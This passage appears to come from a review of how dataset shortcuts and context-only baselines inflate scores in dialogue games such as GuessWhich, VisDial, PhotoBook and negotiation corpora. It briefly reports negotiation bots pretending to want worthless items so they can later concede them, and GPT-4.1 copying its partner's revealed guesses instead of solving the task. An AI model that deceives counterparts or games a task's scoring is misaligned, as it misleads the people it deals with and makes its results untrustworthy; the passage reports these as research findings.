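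Udagawa and Aizawa did not publish this breakdown, so the 13.78 points could have arisen in very different ways. If the full network was right wherever the baseline was, it was also right on about 20% of the examples that the baseline missed. If it was wrong wherever the baseline was right, which is unlikely, it was right on 63% of the examples that the baseline missed. Rerunning the networks and counting the examples that both got right could settle this without collecting new games.

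### When the baseline fails

A baseline at chance does not prove that a dataset is free of shortcuts. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* demonstrated this with an artificial dataset that uses code words. The conditional information in that dataset is as high as possible, yet a program can extract all of it without understanding either sentence. High conditional information therefore proves that the words help with prediction, but not that the program understands them.

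The logic is hard to dispute, since one counterexample is enough, but it is less clear how much it matters for real datasets. The same study includes an experiment on SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs. A classifier that received only the second sentence scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, so the classifier solved 15% of the examples that had seemed to require both sentences. For example, when the classifier received "The young boy is crying" with the extra word "camera", it correctly labelled the pair a contradiction. The most similar training examples were about children who smiled at cameras.

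The same classifier scored 88.3% with both full sentences, so the single noun closed about a quarter of the gap. The study treats this as an artifact because the noun looks useless to people. That judgment may be slightly too strict, since people in front of cameras tend to smile. However, a program that relies on this tendency has still not compared the two sentences.

Baselines can also fail because they are too weak. Brown and colleagues gave a language model multiple-choice questions from two picture benchmarks, without the pictures. It scored 25.5% on VSI-Bench and 24.2% on MMStar, whose makers had selected questions that require the picture. Random guessing would score 25% on MMStar, so by this measure neither benchmark appeared to have much of a problem. After the researchers applied their train-on-the-test-set method, the model scored 39.1% on VSI-Bench but only 29.5% on MMStar. VSI-Bench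 contained regularities that the model could use only after this training. For example, the answer to more than half of its counting questions was "2".

In the picture-guessing game GuessWhich, comparison with a weak caption-only program also makes the dialogue look more useful than it is. Brown and colleagues treat a trained baseline's score as a lower bound on what a stronger baseline could achieve, and OneCommon's 30.22% is a lower bound in the same sense.

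### Should every cue count as spurious?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, took a much stricter view of cues. They argued that in a test of language understanding, no single feature xᵢ of the input should make any answer y more likely than another, so p(y | xᵢ) should be uniform for every feature. Their example is the word "amazing" in a film review. It usually signals a positive review, but it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, so a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. A program that does so has learned how often reviewers use a word in a certain way rather than how words combine to form meanings.

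They also modelled how people introduce such cues. Suppose that a balanced pool has as many negative as positive reviews containing "amazing", but that people discard a fraction *r* of the negative ones and draw again. The positive share becomes 1 / (2 − *r*), so discarding half of the negative ones makes two thirds of those that remain positive. Collecting more reviews in the same way does not reduce this bias and only makes it easier to detect. Their test for it is

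z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

where p̂ is the observed share, p₀ is the share expected without bias and *n* is the number of cases. A value above about 3 would rarely arise by chance in a single test.

OneCommon players chose darker dots in 62.7% of picks and larger dots in 54.3%. Without bias, both figures would be about 50%. If one pick from each of the 6,760 games is treated as an independent case, *z* is about 21 for darkness and 7 for size, so both biases are almost certainly real. But the preference for larger dots is so slight that it would hardly help predict a pick. The test can detect cues, but it does not measure how accurately a program could predict picks from them.

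Three replies appeared within about 18 months. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objected that correlations between a word and a label can have very different causes. If reviewers happen to like pizza, "pizza" will predict a positive review, but replacing it with "sushi" would not change the opinion expressed. "Delicious" also predicts a positive review, and replacing it with "greasy" would change the opinion. Under Gardner and colleagues' rule, both words are spurious. Eisenstein also showed that, even in a tiny artificial grammar, every word is uninformative by itself only if negated and plain sentences are equally common in both positive and negative reviews. Real language will almost never meet that condition. He concluded that deciding which correlations are harmful requires knowledge of the task.

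*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes irrelevant features from necessary ones. A director's name is irrelevant to whether a review is positive, and a good model should give the same answer without it. The word "not" is usually necessary, because removing it can reverse the answer, but it doesn't determine the answer by itself. Trying to erase necessary features from a model's internal representation significantly reduced its performance.

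A program needs to know the dots' shades to follow many OneCommon conversations. Swapping the shades of two dots should change its prediction if a player types "the black one", but not if the player types "the one at the top left". Relying on shade is a problem only when the program does so regardless of what the players said.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) made the most direct challenge in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*. They argued that if single words can mislead a model, so can pairs of words and longer phrases. In one toy dataset, "very good" and "not bad" are positive while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears equally often with each label, but a model can still memorise the four phrases, and would then probably get "not very good" wrong. Balancing every combination of words would prevent this, but would leave the model with nothing to learn.

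They also argued that people need default assumptions. In 2022, a person asked to name the US president would answer "Joe Biden" unless the context suggested another year or a television series. In Bayesian terms, this default is a prior, and a listener without one often could not interpret an ambiguous remark.

These replies are persuasive about what a good model should learn, but they don't answer much of the original argument. Gardner and colleagues accepted that exploiting the word "amazing" is useful for someone who only wants to classify reviews. They objected to treating the resulting score as evidence of linguistic competence, and the same objection applies to OneCommon scores that rely on players' preference for dark dots. Their remedy suits dialogue games poorly, though, because forcing the picks to be uniform would discard ordinary human behaviour. It is more realistic to accept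 an uneven prior, publish the context-only score, and look closely at the games in which the prior gives the wrong answer.

### From available cues to actual use

None of these measures shows whether a particular model uses a cue. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) reports a direct test with sentence pairs. The experimenters took examples that a one-sentence baseline had labelled correctly and edited the other sentence so that the correct label changed. Models trained on both sentences often predicted the new label, even though the unedited sentence still strongly suggested the old one, so they had learned to use the full input despite the cues in their training data.

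A common alternative is to test a model on an unfamiliar dataset and treat a low score as a sign that it relies on shortcuts. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) compares this approach with a more direct measure for question answering, the relative drop in accuracy on questions where a known shortcut does not apply. One such shortcut is to choose an answer that appears near words from the question. Across five shortcuts, the average drop was 3.6% for an ELECTRA model and 4.7% for T5-Large. However, T5-Large scored higher on three of the five unfamiliar datasets, so those scores alone could have suggested that it relied on shortcuts less than ELECTRA did.

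Even a direct test can miss a model's reliance on a cue if it measures the wrong change. When Xu and Gao moved the point where an agent's written reasoning stopped, the models they had trained on the benchmark lost much of their accuracy. But at most 8.4% of the answers at the old stopping point moved to the new one, and most of the wrong answers were elsewhere, towards the end of the log. A researcher who had counted only the answers that moved with the cue would have greatly underestimated how much the models depended on it.

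## Guessing games with pictures

A photograph gives a program far more information than OneCommon's seven dots, and a caption may come close to describing the answer. In most picture games, a designer or a computer chose the target, while OneCommon players chose it themselves. Any cue in the context of those picture games therefore comes mainly from how the designers built them, not from what players like to pick.

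### Finding an object without the phrase

Referring expression recognition, which uses a single phrase instead of a conversation, shows how large such a cue can be. A program receives a photograph, a box around each object and a phrase describing one of the objects, and has to pick that object. In *Visual Referring Expression Recognition*, Cirik, Morency and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2018) trained a program on the photographs and boxes alone. On Google-Ref, a dataset of about 26,000 images, it picked the right object 41.1% of the time, compared with 20.4% for random guessing and 70.5% for the same kind of program with the phrases. About 41% of the latter program's gain over random guessing was therefore possible without the phrases.

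When the image-only program had two guesses, one of them was right 73.1% of the time. Cirik and colleagues point out that this beats the full program's 70.5%, but that figure is for a single guess. With two guesses, the full program scored 92.6% and random guessing scored 40.3%.

They traced the cue to a rule used to build the dataset. Its designers chose an object as a target only if the photograph contained several objects of the same type. In a photograph with three suitcases, a bench and a backpack, the target has to be a suitcase. Of the 90 object types, 43 were targets less than 1% of the times they appeared.

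Cirik and colleagues also built a simpler image-only program, which scored 40.1% with one guess. It rated each object separately by its appearance and position, so it could not directly count suitcases. It had probably learned which types of object tend to come in groups. Adding a second network that read the phrase only to work out the type of object raised the score to just 48.8%. Under the designers' rule, a program needed the phrase to choose between suitcases but could rule out the bench without reading it.

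Current vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, can do something similar without special training. In *Ref-Adv*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced every phrase with "the one" and asked two such models to draw a box around the target. On three older datasets of this kind, the models found the target 35% to 39% of the time, compared with 88% to 93% when they had the real phrases. The researchers also built a harder dataset, Ref-Adv, in which every photograph has at least three objects of the target's type. On that dataset, the models given "the one" found the target only 21% to 23% of the time.

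Dong and colleagues conclude that this kind of bias affects Ref-Adv less. The lower scores without a phrase fit that conclusion, but the models also did much worse on Ref-Adv with the real phrases, at 52% to 58%. On both the old and new datasets, the score without a phrase is roughly 40% of the score with one. A better argument for Ref-Adv is that its photographs contain, on average, about four other objects of the target's type. Picking at random among objects of the right type would succeed at least a fifth of the time, so there is little sign that the models had found any cue beyond the type.

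### GuessWhich and its captions

In GuessWhich, one program sees a photograph and answers questions about it. The other sees only a caption, asks ten questions and then has to find the photograph among 9,628 test images. *The Devil is in the Details* (Testoni, Shekhar and colleagues, 2019) examines how much the questions help.

The questioner never sees the candidate images during the conversation. It converts the caption and the answers into 4,096 numbers, which are its estimate of how an image-recognition network would encode the hidden photograph. It then ranks the candidates by how close their own numbers come to this estimate. The usual score is the mean percentile rank:

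MPR = 100 × (1 − average rank of the right image / number of images)

Random ordering scores about 50. Each point equals about 96 places, so even with a score of 95, the right image ranks about 481st on average.

Researchers measure what the caption contributes by scoring one guess made before the first question and another made after the tenth. The average ranks below are calculated from the formula.

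| Questioner | MPR, caption only | MPR, after ten rounds | Average rank, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-Bot, supervised | 89.11 | 91.19 | 1,048 → 848 |
| Q-Bot, reinforcement learning | 95.72 | 94.19 | 412 → 559 |
| AQM+, trained with its partner | 88.50 | 97.45 | 1,107 → 246 |
| ReCap | 89.38 | 95.54 | 1,022 → 429 |

The supervised Q-Bot, which learned by imitating human dialogues, gained only two points from ten rounds of questions. Another version then practised the game and received a reward whenever its estimate moved closer to the photograph. It scored much higher from the caption alone but lost 1.5 points during the conversation. The loss may be only about 0.3, because elsewhere Testoni and colleagues report a score of 95.43 for this version after ten rounds and list 94.19 as its score with a different set of captions. Either way, the questions did not help. In one game, this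 Q-Bot asked whether there were any people and then asked "is it sunny?" nine times.

The percentages understate how much the conversation helped the other two programs. ReCap, which Testoni and colleagues designed to reread the caption before every question, gained only six points, but its average rank improved from about 1,022 to 429. AQM+, which picks the question it calculates will be most informative, improved even more. After the conversation, both programs ranked fewer than half as many images above the right one.

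But a better reader of captions might not have needed the conversation. The caption-only scores in the table come from programs that had learned from captions and dialogues together, so Testoni and colleagues also trained ReCap's guesser separately on different inputs. These scores use captions written by people:

| Input to the guesser | MPR |
|---|---|
| Caption, word meanings learned from scratch | 49.99 |
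| Dialogue, word meanings learned from scratch | 49.99 |
| Caption and dialogue, word meanings learned from scratch | 94.92 |
| Caption, pretrained sentence features | 96.90 |

The first three rows seem to show that the guesser needs both the caption and the dialogue. In the last row, the guesser received the caption through the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network already trained on other text to represent sentences. It beat the complete ReCap program, which scored 95.65 with the same captions and ten rounds of questions. Testoni and colleagues conclude that the dialogues serve mainly as a "language incubator", giving the program enough text to learn what words mean but adding little information about the particular photograph.

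The two guessers that scored 49.99 had probably learned to ignore their inputs, in which case their scores don't show how much information a caption or a dialogue contains. A guesser that produces the same 4,096 numbers in every game always ranks the images in the same order. Each image is the target once, so the average rank is (1 + 9,628) / 2 = 4,814.5, which gives an MPR of 49.99 after rounding. Random orderings would typically miss this figure by about 0.3 points, so two of them are unlikely to both hit it.

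Human conversations did not help ReCap much either, and its score barely rose after the third round. The conversations come from VisDial, a dataset for which pairs of people chatted about a photograph that only one of them could see. They may have helped little because nobody had to pick the photograph out from others, so the questioners had no particular reason to ask about details that would distinguish it.

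Results also varied widely between games, which the average does not show. With human dialogues, ReCap ranked the right image in the top 100 in about half of the games, but did worse than chance in 126. These make up only 1.3% of the total but add at least 63 places to the average rank. Many had a misleading caption or one with a word outside ReCap's vocabulary. One such word was "roosters", and ReCap ranked the right image, a photograph of a rooster's neck, 7,006th. The guesser with pretrained features ranked it 1,082nd from the caption alone.

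### The dispute over Visual Dialog

Researchers mainly use VisDial to test the player who answers. A program receives a photograph, its caption, the earlier questions and answers, and a new question. It then ranks 100 candidate answers, one of which is the answer a person gave.

In *Visual Dialogue without Vision or Dialogue*, Massiceti, Dokania and colleagues (2018) ranked the answers without using the photograph or the earlier conversation. They represented each question and each answer as the average of ready-made numerical codes for its words. They then used canonical correlation analysis, a statistical method from the 1930s, to weight these codes so that questions and their answers correlated as strongly as possible. For each new question, they ranked the candidate answers by how well they matched the question. Their model took two seconds to train and had about 180,000 adjustable numbers,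 while the neural networks they compared it with had around 20 million.

On average, this method ranked the human answer 16th, compared with 14th for the best network and 17th for another well-known one. Massiceti and colleagues took this as evidence of an unwanted bias in the data, since programs could apparently answer questions about a photograph without seeing it.

The creators of VisDial disagreed. In *Response to "Visual Dialogue without Vision or Dialogue"*, Das, Parikh and Batra (2019) objected that only one measure, the mean rank, supported the claim. They listed the other scores:

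| Predictor | Right answer ranked first (%) | Mean reciprocal rank | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer prior | 23.55 | 0.374 | 26.50 |
| Massiceti and colleagues, question only | 16.77 | 0.303 | 16.21 |
| Neural network, question only | 39.78 | 0.505 | 17.89 |
| Neural network, question and image | 42.04 | 0.520 | 16.84 |
| Neural network, question, image and history | 41.83 | 0.520 | 17.07 |

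The measures disagree because they penalise mistakes differently. Suppose one program ranks the right answers to two questions 1st and 31st, while another ranks both 16th. Both have a mean rank of 16. The mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by each rank, is 0.52 for the first program and 0.06 for the second. The correlation method rarely ranked the right answer very low, but it put the right answer first less often than the answer prior, a baseline that favours common answers and ignores even the question.

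Massiceti and colleagues replied that the rankings were unreliable, because many candidates are equally good answers. For the question "Does she have long hair?", their method ranked "No, it is short hair" first and the human answer, "No", 41st. This is a fair criticism of the test, but their method also did worse than the networks when every acceptable answer got credit. The VisDial team had already asked four people to mark all the acceptable answers and introduced a score based on them. The correlation method got 0.35 on that score, compared with 0.51 to 0.53 for the networks.

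Das and colleagues were therefore right about the comparison, but their own table is better evidence for the broader worry than the correlation method was. A network that read only the question ranked the right answer first 39.78% of the time. Adding the image and the history raised this by only two points, and the history added nothing beyond the image. Das and colleagues noted that their original paper had already reported this pattern, and accepted that VisDial "likely has many biases". Other researchers later built a smaller test set, VisDialConv, from questions that do depend on the history.

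Despite the title of the 2018 paper, every question-only program still used part of the conversation, the question itself. The results show how programs perform without the picture and earlier turns, so they do not measure nonlinguistic selection bias. The answer prior comes closer to measuring it because it ranks answers without using the question. It puts the right answer first 23.55% of the time, compared with 1% for a random choice among 100 candidates.

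### Targets drawn at random

In *Dialog without Dialog Data*, Cogswell, Lu and colleagues (2020) redesigned GuessWhich. They dropped the caption because it "leaves little room for the dialog to add information", and replaced the thousands of hidden candidates with a pool of two, four or nine images that the questioner can see from the start. The other player's target is a random image from the pool.

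With this design, if every image in a pool of *P* is equally likely to be the target, a program that ignores the answers will choose correctly 1/*P* of the time on average, however conspicuous some of the images are. With nine images, that is 11%. To score higher, a program needs information from the other player, although the two might not exchange it in ordinary language. Cogswell and colleagues found that rewarding programs only for winning could make their questions unintelligible to people. To limit this, they kept the part of the program that produces sentences fixed during practice.

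The target is also random in *GuessWhat?!*, a game in which one player asks yes-or-no questions to find an object in a photograph. The questioner can see the photograph from the start but gets the list of possible objects only when it is time to guess. Each photograph has three to twenty objects, with an average of about eight. A random guesser is right 17.1% of the time, more than the one in eight that the average would suggest, because it does much better on photographs with few objects.

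De Vries and colleagues trained a guesser that received the type and position of each object but not the photograph. It scored 61.3% with the human dialogues, and adding features of the photograph lowered the score to 60.5%. *An Empirical Study on the Generalization Power of Neural Representations* (2021) lists later programs, the best of which scored 71.8%, but it too has no score for a trained guesser without the dialogue.

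The random draw limits what a trained guesser could achieve without the dialogue. If the computer was equally likely to choose each object, no rule based on the objects alone could average more than 17.1%. Dropping the games that players lost would weaken this argument, because people find small objects less often and the remaining targets would tend to be larger. But the test set apparently included those games, since people scored 90.8% on it and would have scored 100% otherwise. So most of the 44-point lead over random guessing probably came from the dialogue.

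Even in a test set of winning games, an object's size would probably be only a modest cue to whether it was the target. Players nearly always found the largest objects and found the smallest about 60% of the time. In a photograph with one of the largest objects and seven of the smallest, the large one would therefore be the target in 1 / (1 + 7 × 0.6), or about 19%, of the winning games, instead of the 12.5% expected by chance. Location and type also affected players' success, so a guesser that combined all these cues might do somewhat better.

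A random target protects against guessing from the context, but a program can still guess well without reading the dialogue carefully. In one game from the corpus, the questioner asks "Is it a snowboard?" and the answer is yes. A program that looks only for the last type of object to get a "yes" can eliminate everything except the snowboards, and will often be right if there are only one or two.

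### PhotoBook and memorised layouts

In PhotoBook, two people each see a page of six similar photographs, such as six scenes with a person and a cat. Three photographs on each page are highlighted, and the players chat to work out whether their partner has them too. They then mark each highlighted photograph as "common" or "different". A game has five rounds, each with new pages. *The PhotoBook Dataset* (Haber, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2019) contains 2,506 games, in which pairs got an average of 28.62 of their 30 labels right.

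The players do not choose a target here either, because the pages determine the right labels. However, Haber and colleagues wanted many descriptions of each photograph, so they made only 60 versions of the game, and people played each version about 41 times. Each theme has only five pairs of pages. A program that has seen a pair in training could recognise one player's six photographs, retrieve the partner's page and label everything correctly without reading the conversation.

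Wu, Chou and Li (2023), in *Listener Model for the PhotoBook Referential Game*, suspected that their program was doing this. Its inputs were the dialogue and scores for how well each message matched each photograph. In the main test, which used entirely new themes, it got 77.3% of the labels right, compared with 50% for random guessing and 94.5% for people. When they divided the training data in two other ways, the program scored 97.4% with new players but familiar pairs of pages, and only 63.7% with familiar themes but new pairs.

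This gap is strong evidence of memorisation, because people produced the dialogues in much the same way in both cases. However, Wu and colleagues did not report a score for a context-only program, which would see the photographs but not the dialogue, so it is unclear how much of the 97.4% could have been achieved from the photographs alone. The 77.3% is more reliable, because no photograph in that test appeared in training. But "common" and "different" may not be equally frequent among the highlighted photographs, so a context-only program might do slightly better than 50% on that test too.

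More recent models have used another shortcut in the same game. In *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground* (Imai, İnan and colleagues, 2025), copies of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku played three rounds with each other. They often revealed their guesses in the conversation and then changed them to match their partner's. GPT-4.1 did best, averaging 15.02 points out of 18, while people averaged 16.62.

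Copying should usually be a bad strategy because the players have different photographs. But each player gives only three labels, so there are eight combinations, and both players happened to need the same combination in 56 of the 150 rounds. GPT-4.1 scored 1.10 points more (out of 6) in those rounds than in the others. For people, the difference was less than 0.1, so those rounds were probably not much easier in themselves. Telling GPT-4.1 not to reveal its guesses reduced its difference to 0.26.

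If GPT-4.1 had done only as well in the matching rounds as in the others, its total would have been about 13.8 points, close to GPT-4o-mini's 13.52, which also benefited from matching labels. A context-only baseline would not detect this shortcut, because a model has to read its partner's guesses to copy them.

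## Bargaining and deception games

When a computer picks the target of a guessing game at random, a program has no clue to the target outside the dialogue. Randomization helps much less in a bargaining game because the players respond to the prices and values the computer draws, so the deal depends on numbers that a program can read before the conversation starts.

### Predicting the price of a used bike

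In the CraigslistBargain corpus, pairs of people haggle in writing over items from 1,402 advertisements for phones, bikes, housing, furniture, cars and electronics. Both people see the listing price, and the buyer also has a secret target price. In *Exploring Early Prediction of Buyer-Seller Negotiation Outcomes* (2020), Chawla, Lucas and colleagues tried to predict the agreed price from the first 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the conversation. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within 10% of the agreed price. They excluded failed negotiations, about a quarter of the corpus, which left 3,854 dialogues for training and 630 for testing. They also deleted the formal offers at the end of the dialogues, because these contain the agreed price.

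In one of their examples, a bike with a listing price of $300 and a target price of $150 sold for $200. BERT, a language model they fine-tuned for the task, predicted $225.91 after the first fifth of the dialogue. By then the buyer had only asked how long the seller had owned the bike, and the prediction was within a dollar of the midpoint between the listing and target prices. After three fifths, the buyer had offered $150 and the seller $225, and BERT predicted $196.70. Splitting the difference between the two offers gives $187.50, which also counts as correct. After four fifths, both players had typed "$200".

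These are the percentages of correct predictions on the test set:

| Predictor | First 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | Whole dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing price | 20.9 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 20.9 |
| Buyer's target price | 49.1 | 49.1 | 49.1 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Listing price × average ratio | 56.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| Recurrent network | 58.9 | 55.1 | 54.0 | 59.0 | 56.2 |
| Random forest, "task-specific" features | 65.8 | 66.3 | 74.8 | 86.0 | 87.6 |
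| Random forest, with language features added | 67.2 | 69.1 | 75.3 | 88.8 | 89.5 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 66.6 | 67.9 | 73.9 | 91.4 | 92.4 |

For the third row, Chawla and colleagues divided each agreed price in the training data by its listing price, averaged these ratios, and multiplied each new listing price by the average. The recurrent network received the category, title, target price and messages, yet it averaged 56.6%, no better than this simple calculation, probably because it couldn't learn enough English from fewer than 4,000 dialogues to use the messages well. BERT, which had already been trained on other text, did much better with the same input.

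BERT's score rose most between 60% and 80% of the dialogue, from 73.9% to 91.4%. By then, many players have probably typed the final price or something close to it, as happened with the bike. When Chawla and colleagues gave BERT only the agreed price, to check that it could turn a written number into a prediction, it was right more than 90% of the time. Its high score on whole dialogues may therefore depend largely on finding the right number.

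The random forest, which combines the predictions of 100 decision trees, uses part of the conversation even when it is limited to the "task-specific" features. These are the product category, the buyer's target price and the most recent price each player has quoted. The quoted prices come from the chat, so this version of the forest is not a context-only baseline. By the end of the chat, it got 87.6% of prices right from these features.

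Its score of 65.8% after the first fifth of the dialogue is closer to a context-only score. The average dialogue has about nine turns, so a fifth is roughly two messages, and many players won't have named a price by then. Most of the nine-point lead over the multiplication rule probably came from the target price and the category. Results from a forest trained without the quoted prices would settle this, but Chawla and colleagues did not report any.

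Chawla and colleagues measured what almost 300 language features added, including counts of questions, pronouns and emotional words. The gains were 1.4, 2.8, 0.5, 2.8 and 1.9 points at the five stages. They concluded that linguistic cues help even early in a negotiation, but the evidence is weak. With 630 test dialogues, each score has a standard error of between one and two points. On the smaller tuning set, adding the features lowered the best score by 0.7 points after two fifths of the dialogue. The features also slightly increased the average error in dollars at four of the five stages, although a few expensive cars or homes can dominate that measure.

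The results show only that these particular word counts added little to predictions based on the prices. The messages may still contain much more information, since a count of emotional words would miss the difference between "I can't pay more than $200" and "I could pay $200 more".

Joshi, Balachandran and colleagues (2021), in *DIALOGRAPH*, made the same corpus harder to predict from its prices. They measured the outcome as

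r = (agreed price − target price) / (listing price − target price)

which is 0 if the buyer pays the target price and 1 if the buyer pays the full listing price. For the bike, it is (200 − 150) / (300 − 150), or one third. They then sorted the deals into five classes of equal size, so a constant guess is right only about 20% of the time. Their best two programs scored 53% to 54%.

However, 20% is chance level, and a predictor trained only on the context might beat it. For example, buyers may get better discounts on furniture than on phones, or do worse when their target is unrealistically low. Joshi and colleagues did not include such a predictor. They also converted the prices in the messages to fractions of the listing price instead of removing them, so their programs could still use the offers.

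### Buying a house with numbers alone

Researchers can also measure how much the negotiation itself depends on language by withholding it from the players. *Language of Bargaining* (Heddaya, Dworkin and colleagues, 2023) did this with a teaching exercise about a house. Everyone saw a listing price of $240,000 and recent prices for similar homes. Each buyer privately valued the house at $235,000 and each seller at $225,000. Participants played one round by typing only numerical offers and another, with a new partner, by talking over an audio call.

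| | Numbers only | Talking |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations | 230 | 178 |
| Reached a deal | 90.0% | 97.2% |
| Average price | $229,900 | $229,800 |
| Standard deviation of prices | $10,400 | $3,100 |
| New offers per negotiation | 17.9 | 6.1 |
| Duration | 9.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes |

The average price was almost the same in both conditions, and very close to $230,000, the midpoint of the two private values. Talking helped people reach a deal more often, faster and with fewer offers. It also made the prices much more similar, which made them easier to predict without the conversation. A program that always answered $230,000 would be within 10% of any price from about $209,000 to $255,000, which should include nearly every deal reached by talking. It would score almost perfectly on the measure that Chawla and colleagues used, without understanding the negotiations.

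Heddaya and colleagues set a harder task, predicting whether the price would be above or below $230,000. They excluded failed negotiations and deals at exactly $230,000, which left 119 of the 178 conversations. Since about 173 pairs reached a deal, around 54 must have agreed on exactly $230,000. The rules forbade players from revealing their private values, so the pairs could not have calculated the midpoint openly. They may have chosen $230,000 partly because round numbers are focal points.

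This design makes the best possible context-only score easy to find. Every pair had the same house and the same values, so a program that didn't see the conversation could do no better than always naming the more common winner. Heddaya and colleagues also replaced every number in the transcripts with a placeholder so their programs couldn't simply follow the offers.

The best accuracy was 63.1%, from a simple classifier that used the categories of words each player had used at each stage, but not how often they appeared. For example, sellers who asked questions early tended to get higher prices. A version based on individual words reached 58.9%, and a neural network given the whole transcript did worse than the simple classifiers. With 119 conversations, the margin of error is about nine points either way, and 63.1% is the highest of several results for different portions of the conversation.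 The words may have carried some information about who would win, but these experiments found little of it after the prices were removed.

### Dividing books, hats and balls

A division of several items has more possible outcomes than a yes-or-no prediction, but the players' values rule out many of them. In *Deal or No Deal?*, two people divide five to seven items, and each player's values for the whole collection add up to 10 points. Suppose Ann and Ben have to divide one book, one hat and three balls (the values are invented but follow the rules):

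| | Book | Hat | Each ball | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's values | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 + 6 + 3 = 10 |
| Ben's values | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 + 0 + 6 = 10 |

There are 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 ways to divide the items. Eight of them give Ann the hat:

| Ann gets | Ben gets | Ann's points | Ben's points | Pareto-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hat | Book, 3 balls | 6 | 10 | Yes |
| Hat, 1 ball | Book, 2 balls | 7 | 8 | Yes |
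| Hat, 2 balls | Book, 1 ball | 8 | 6 | Yes |
| Hat, 3 balls | Book | 9 | 4 | Yes |
| Hat, book | 3 balls | 7 | 6 | No |
| Hat, book, 1 ball | 2 balls | 8 | 4 | No |
| Hat, book, 2 balls | 1 ball | 9 | 2 | No |
| Everything | Nothing | 10 | 0 | Yes |

A division is Pareto-optimal if neither player could get more points without the other getting fewer. Giving Ann the hat and the book is not Pareto-optimal, because if she swapped the book for one ball, she would still have 7 points and Ben would have 8 instead of 6. The eight divisions that give Ben the hat aren't Pareto-optimal either, because the hat is worth nothing to him and 6 points to Ann.

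Only five of the 16 divisions are Pareto-optimal, and Ben has no reason to accept the one that gives Ann everything. If the players also want a fairly even result, the most likely deal gives Ann 7 points and Ben 8. Lewis and colleagues found that 76.9% of the deals in their corpus were Pareto-optimal. If that share applied to Ann and Ben and was split evenly among the five options, each would account for about 15% of deals, compared with 6% if all 16 divisions were equally likely.

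A program in the actual task is given only one player's values, which makes prediction harder. If it is given Ben's, the hat is worth nothing to him, so under the game's rules it must be worth something to Ann. If it is given Ann's, it can calculate that she would get at most 4 points without the hat, so she will probably insist on it. Either way, it can predict who gets the hat. It has less information for predicting who gets the book and the balls, and there the conversation could help a lot.

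Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 dialogues from 2,236 scenarios, each a combination of items and values, and kept the test scenarios out of training. A program therefore could not predict a test outcome by memorizing how earlier players had divided the items in the same scenario, as it might by memorizing a pair of pages in PhotoBook.

Their main results measure how well programs predict the wording of messages and how well they negotiate, but not how well people's deals can be predicted from the items and values alone. Anyone with the corpus could measure this by training the deal-predicting part of the program on blank dialogues. About one pair in five failed to agree, so such a study would also have to decide whether to count "no deal" as an outcome.

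The values can even predict the outcome better than the words. Lewis and colleagues noticed that their trained programs sometimes pretended to want a worthless item so they could later concede it. If Ben used this trick, a reader who believed him would expect him to get the hat, but a program that used only his values would not.

### Forecasting the end of a negotiation

CaSiNo is a similar game with more incentive to cooperate. In its 1,030 dialogues, neighbours at a campsite negotiate over extra packages of food, water and firewood (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems*). Each player has a private ranking of the three items. If every ranking were equally likely for each player, two neighbours would have the same first choice in a third of the games and an obvious trade available in the rest. A program given both rankings could therefore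 guess which pairs would end up satisfied, but with only one ranking it would have to learn the partner's priorities from the conversation.

In *Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?*, Sicilia, Kim and colleagues (2024) gave language models part of a conversation from one of eight corpora and asked them to estimate the probability of an outcome, such as both CaSiNo players being happy, a *Deal or No Deal?* pair agreeing, or the buyer getting the better deal on Craigslist. The other corpora included arguments on Wikipedia and requests for charitable donations.

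The researchers graded the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Always forecasting an event's base rate *p*, the share of games in which it happens, gives a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*). With agreement in 80.1% of *Deal or No Deal?* games, that is about 0.16. They then calculated a skill score:

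skill = 1 − (Brier score of the model / Brier score of the reference forecast)

GPT-4's skill score relative to the true base rate averaged 8.5% across the corpora after the researchers corrected its forecasts using about 250 examples from each corpus. Without the correction, it averaged 3.8%. The paper's headline figure of up to 9% is measured against an easier reference, a deliberately inaccurate base rate that GPT-4 was also given.

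A base rate, like random guessing, is a weak comparison because it gives every game in a corpus the same probability, whatever the prices, values or rankings. If two neighbours both say they need firewood most, a model may correctly forecast an unhappy ending, but a program with both rankings could have made that forecast before they spoke. Comparing GPT-4 with a trained context-only predictor would show how much the conversation added to what the setup already predicted. Sicilia and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that the models may be exploiting "superficial" correlations instead of understanding what the speakers want.

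### Detecting lies in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players control European powers just before the First World War. They exchange private messages, then write their orders and reveal them at the same time. Players gain strength by capturing supply centres, usually with help from allies whom they may later betray. A player's promise to support a neighbour may be sincere or preparation for an attack.

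The main public corpus of these lies contains 17,289 messages from 12 games. Senders marked whether each message was a lie, and recipients marked whether they believed it. Each message also comes with the season, the year, the player's score and the difference between the two players' scores, according to the documentation page, *diplomacy data* (Peskov, Cheng and colleagues, 2020). In the page's sample conversation between Russia and Turkey, the difference starts at 1 point in 1901 and reaches 7 in 1905.

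A researcher could use these numbers to test whether the state of the game predicts lies without the messages. It probably does to some extent, because a player who is about to attack a neighbour has more reason to lie than one who needs that neighbour's help, and the balance of power may indicate which situation the player is in.

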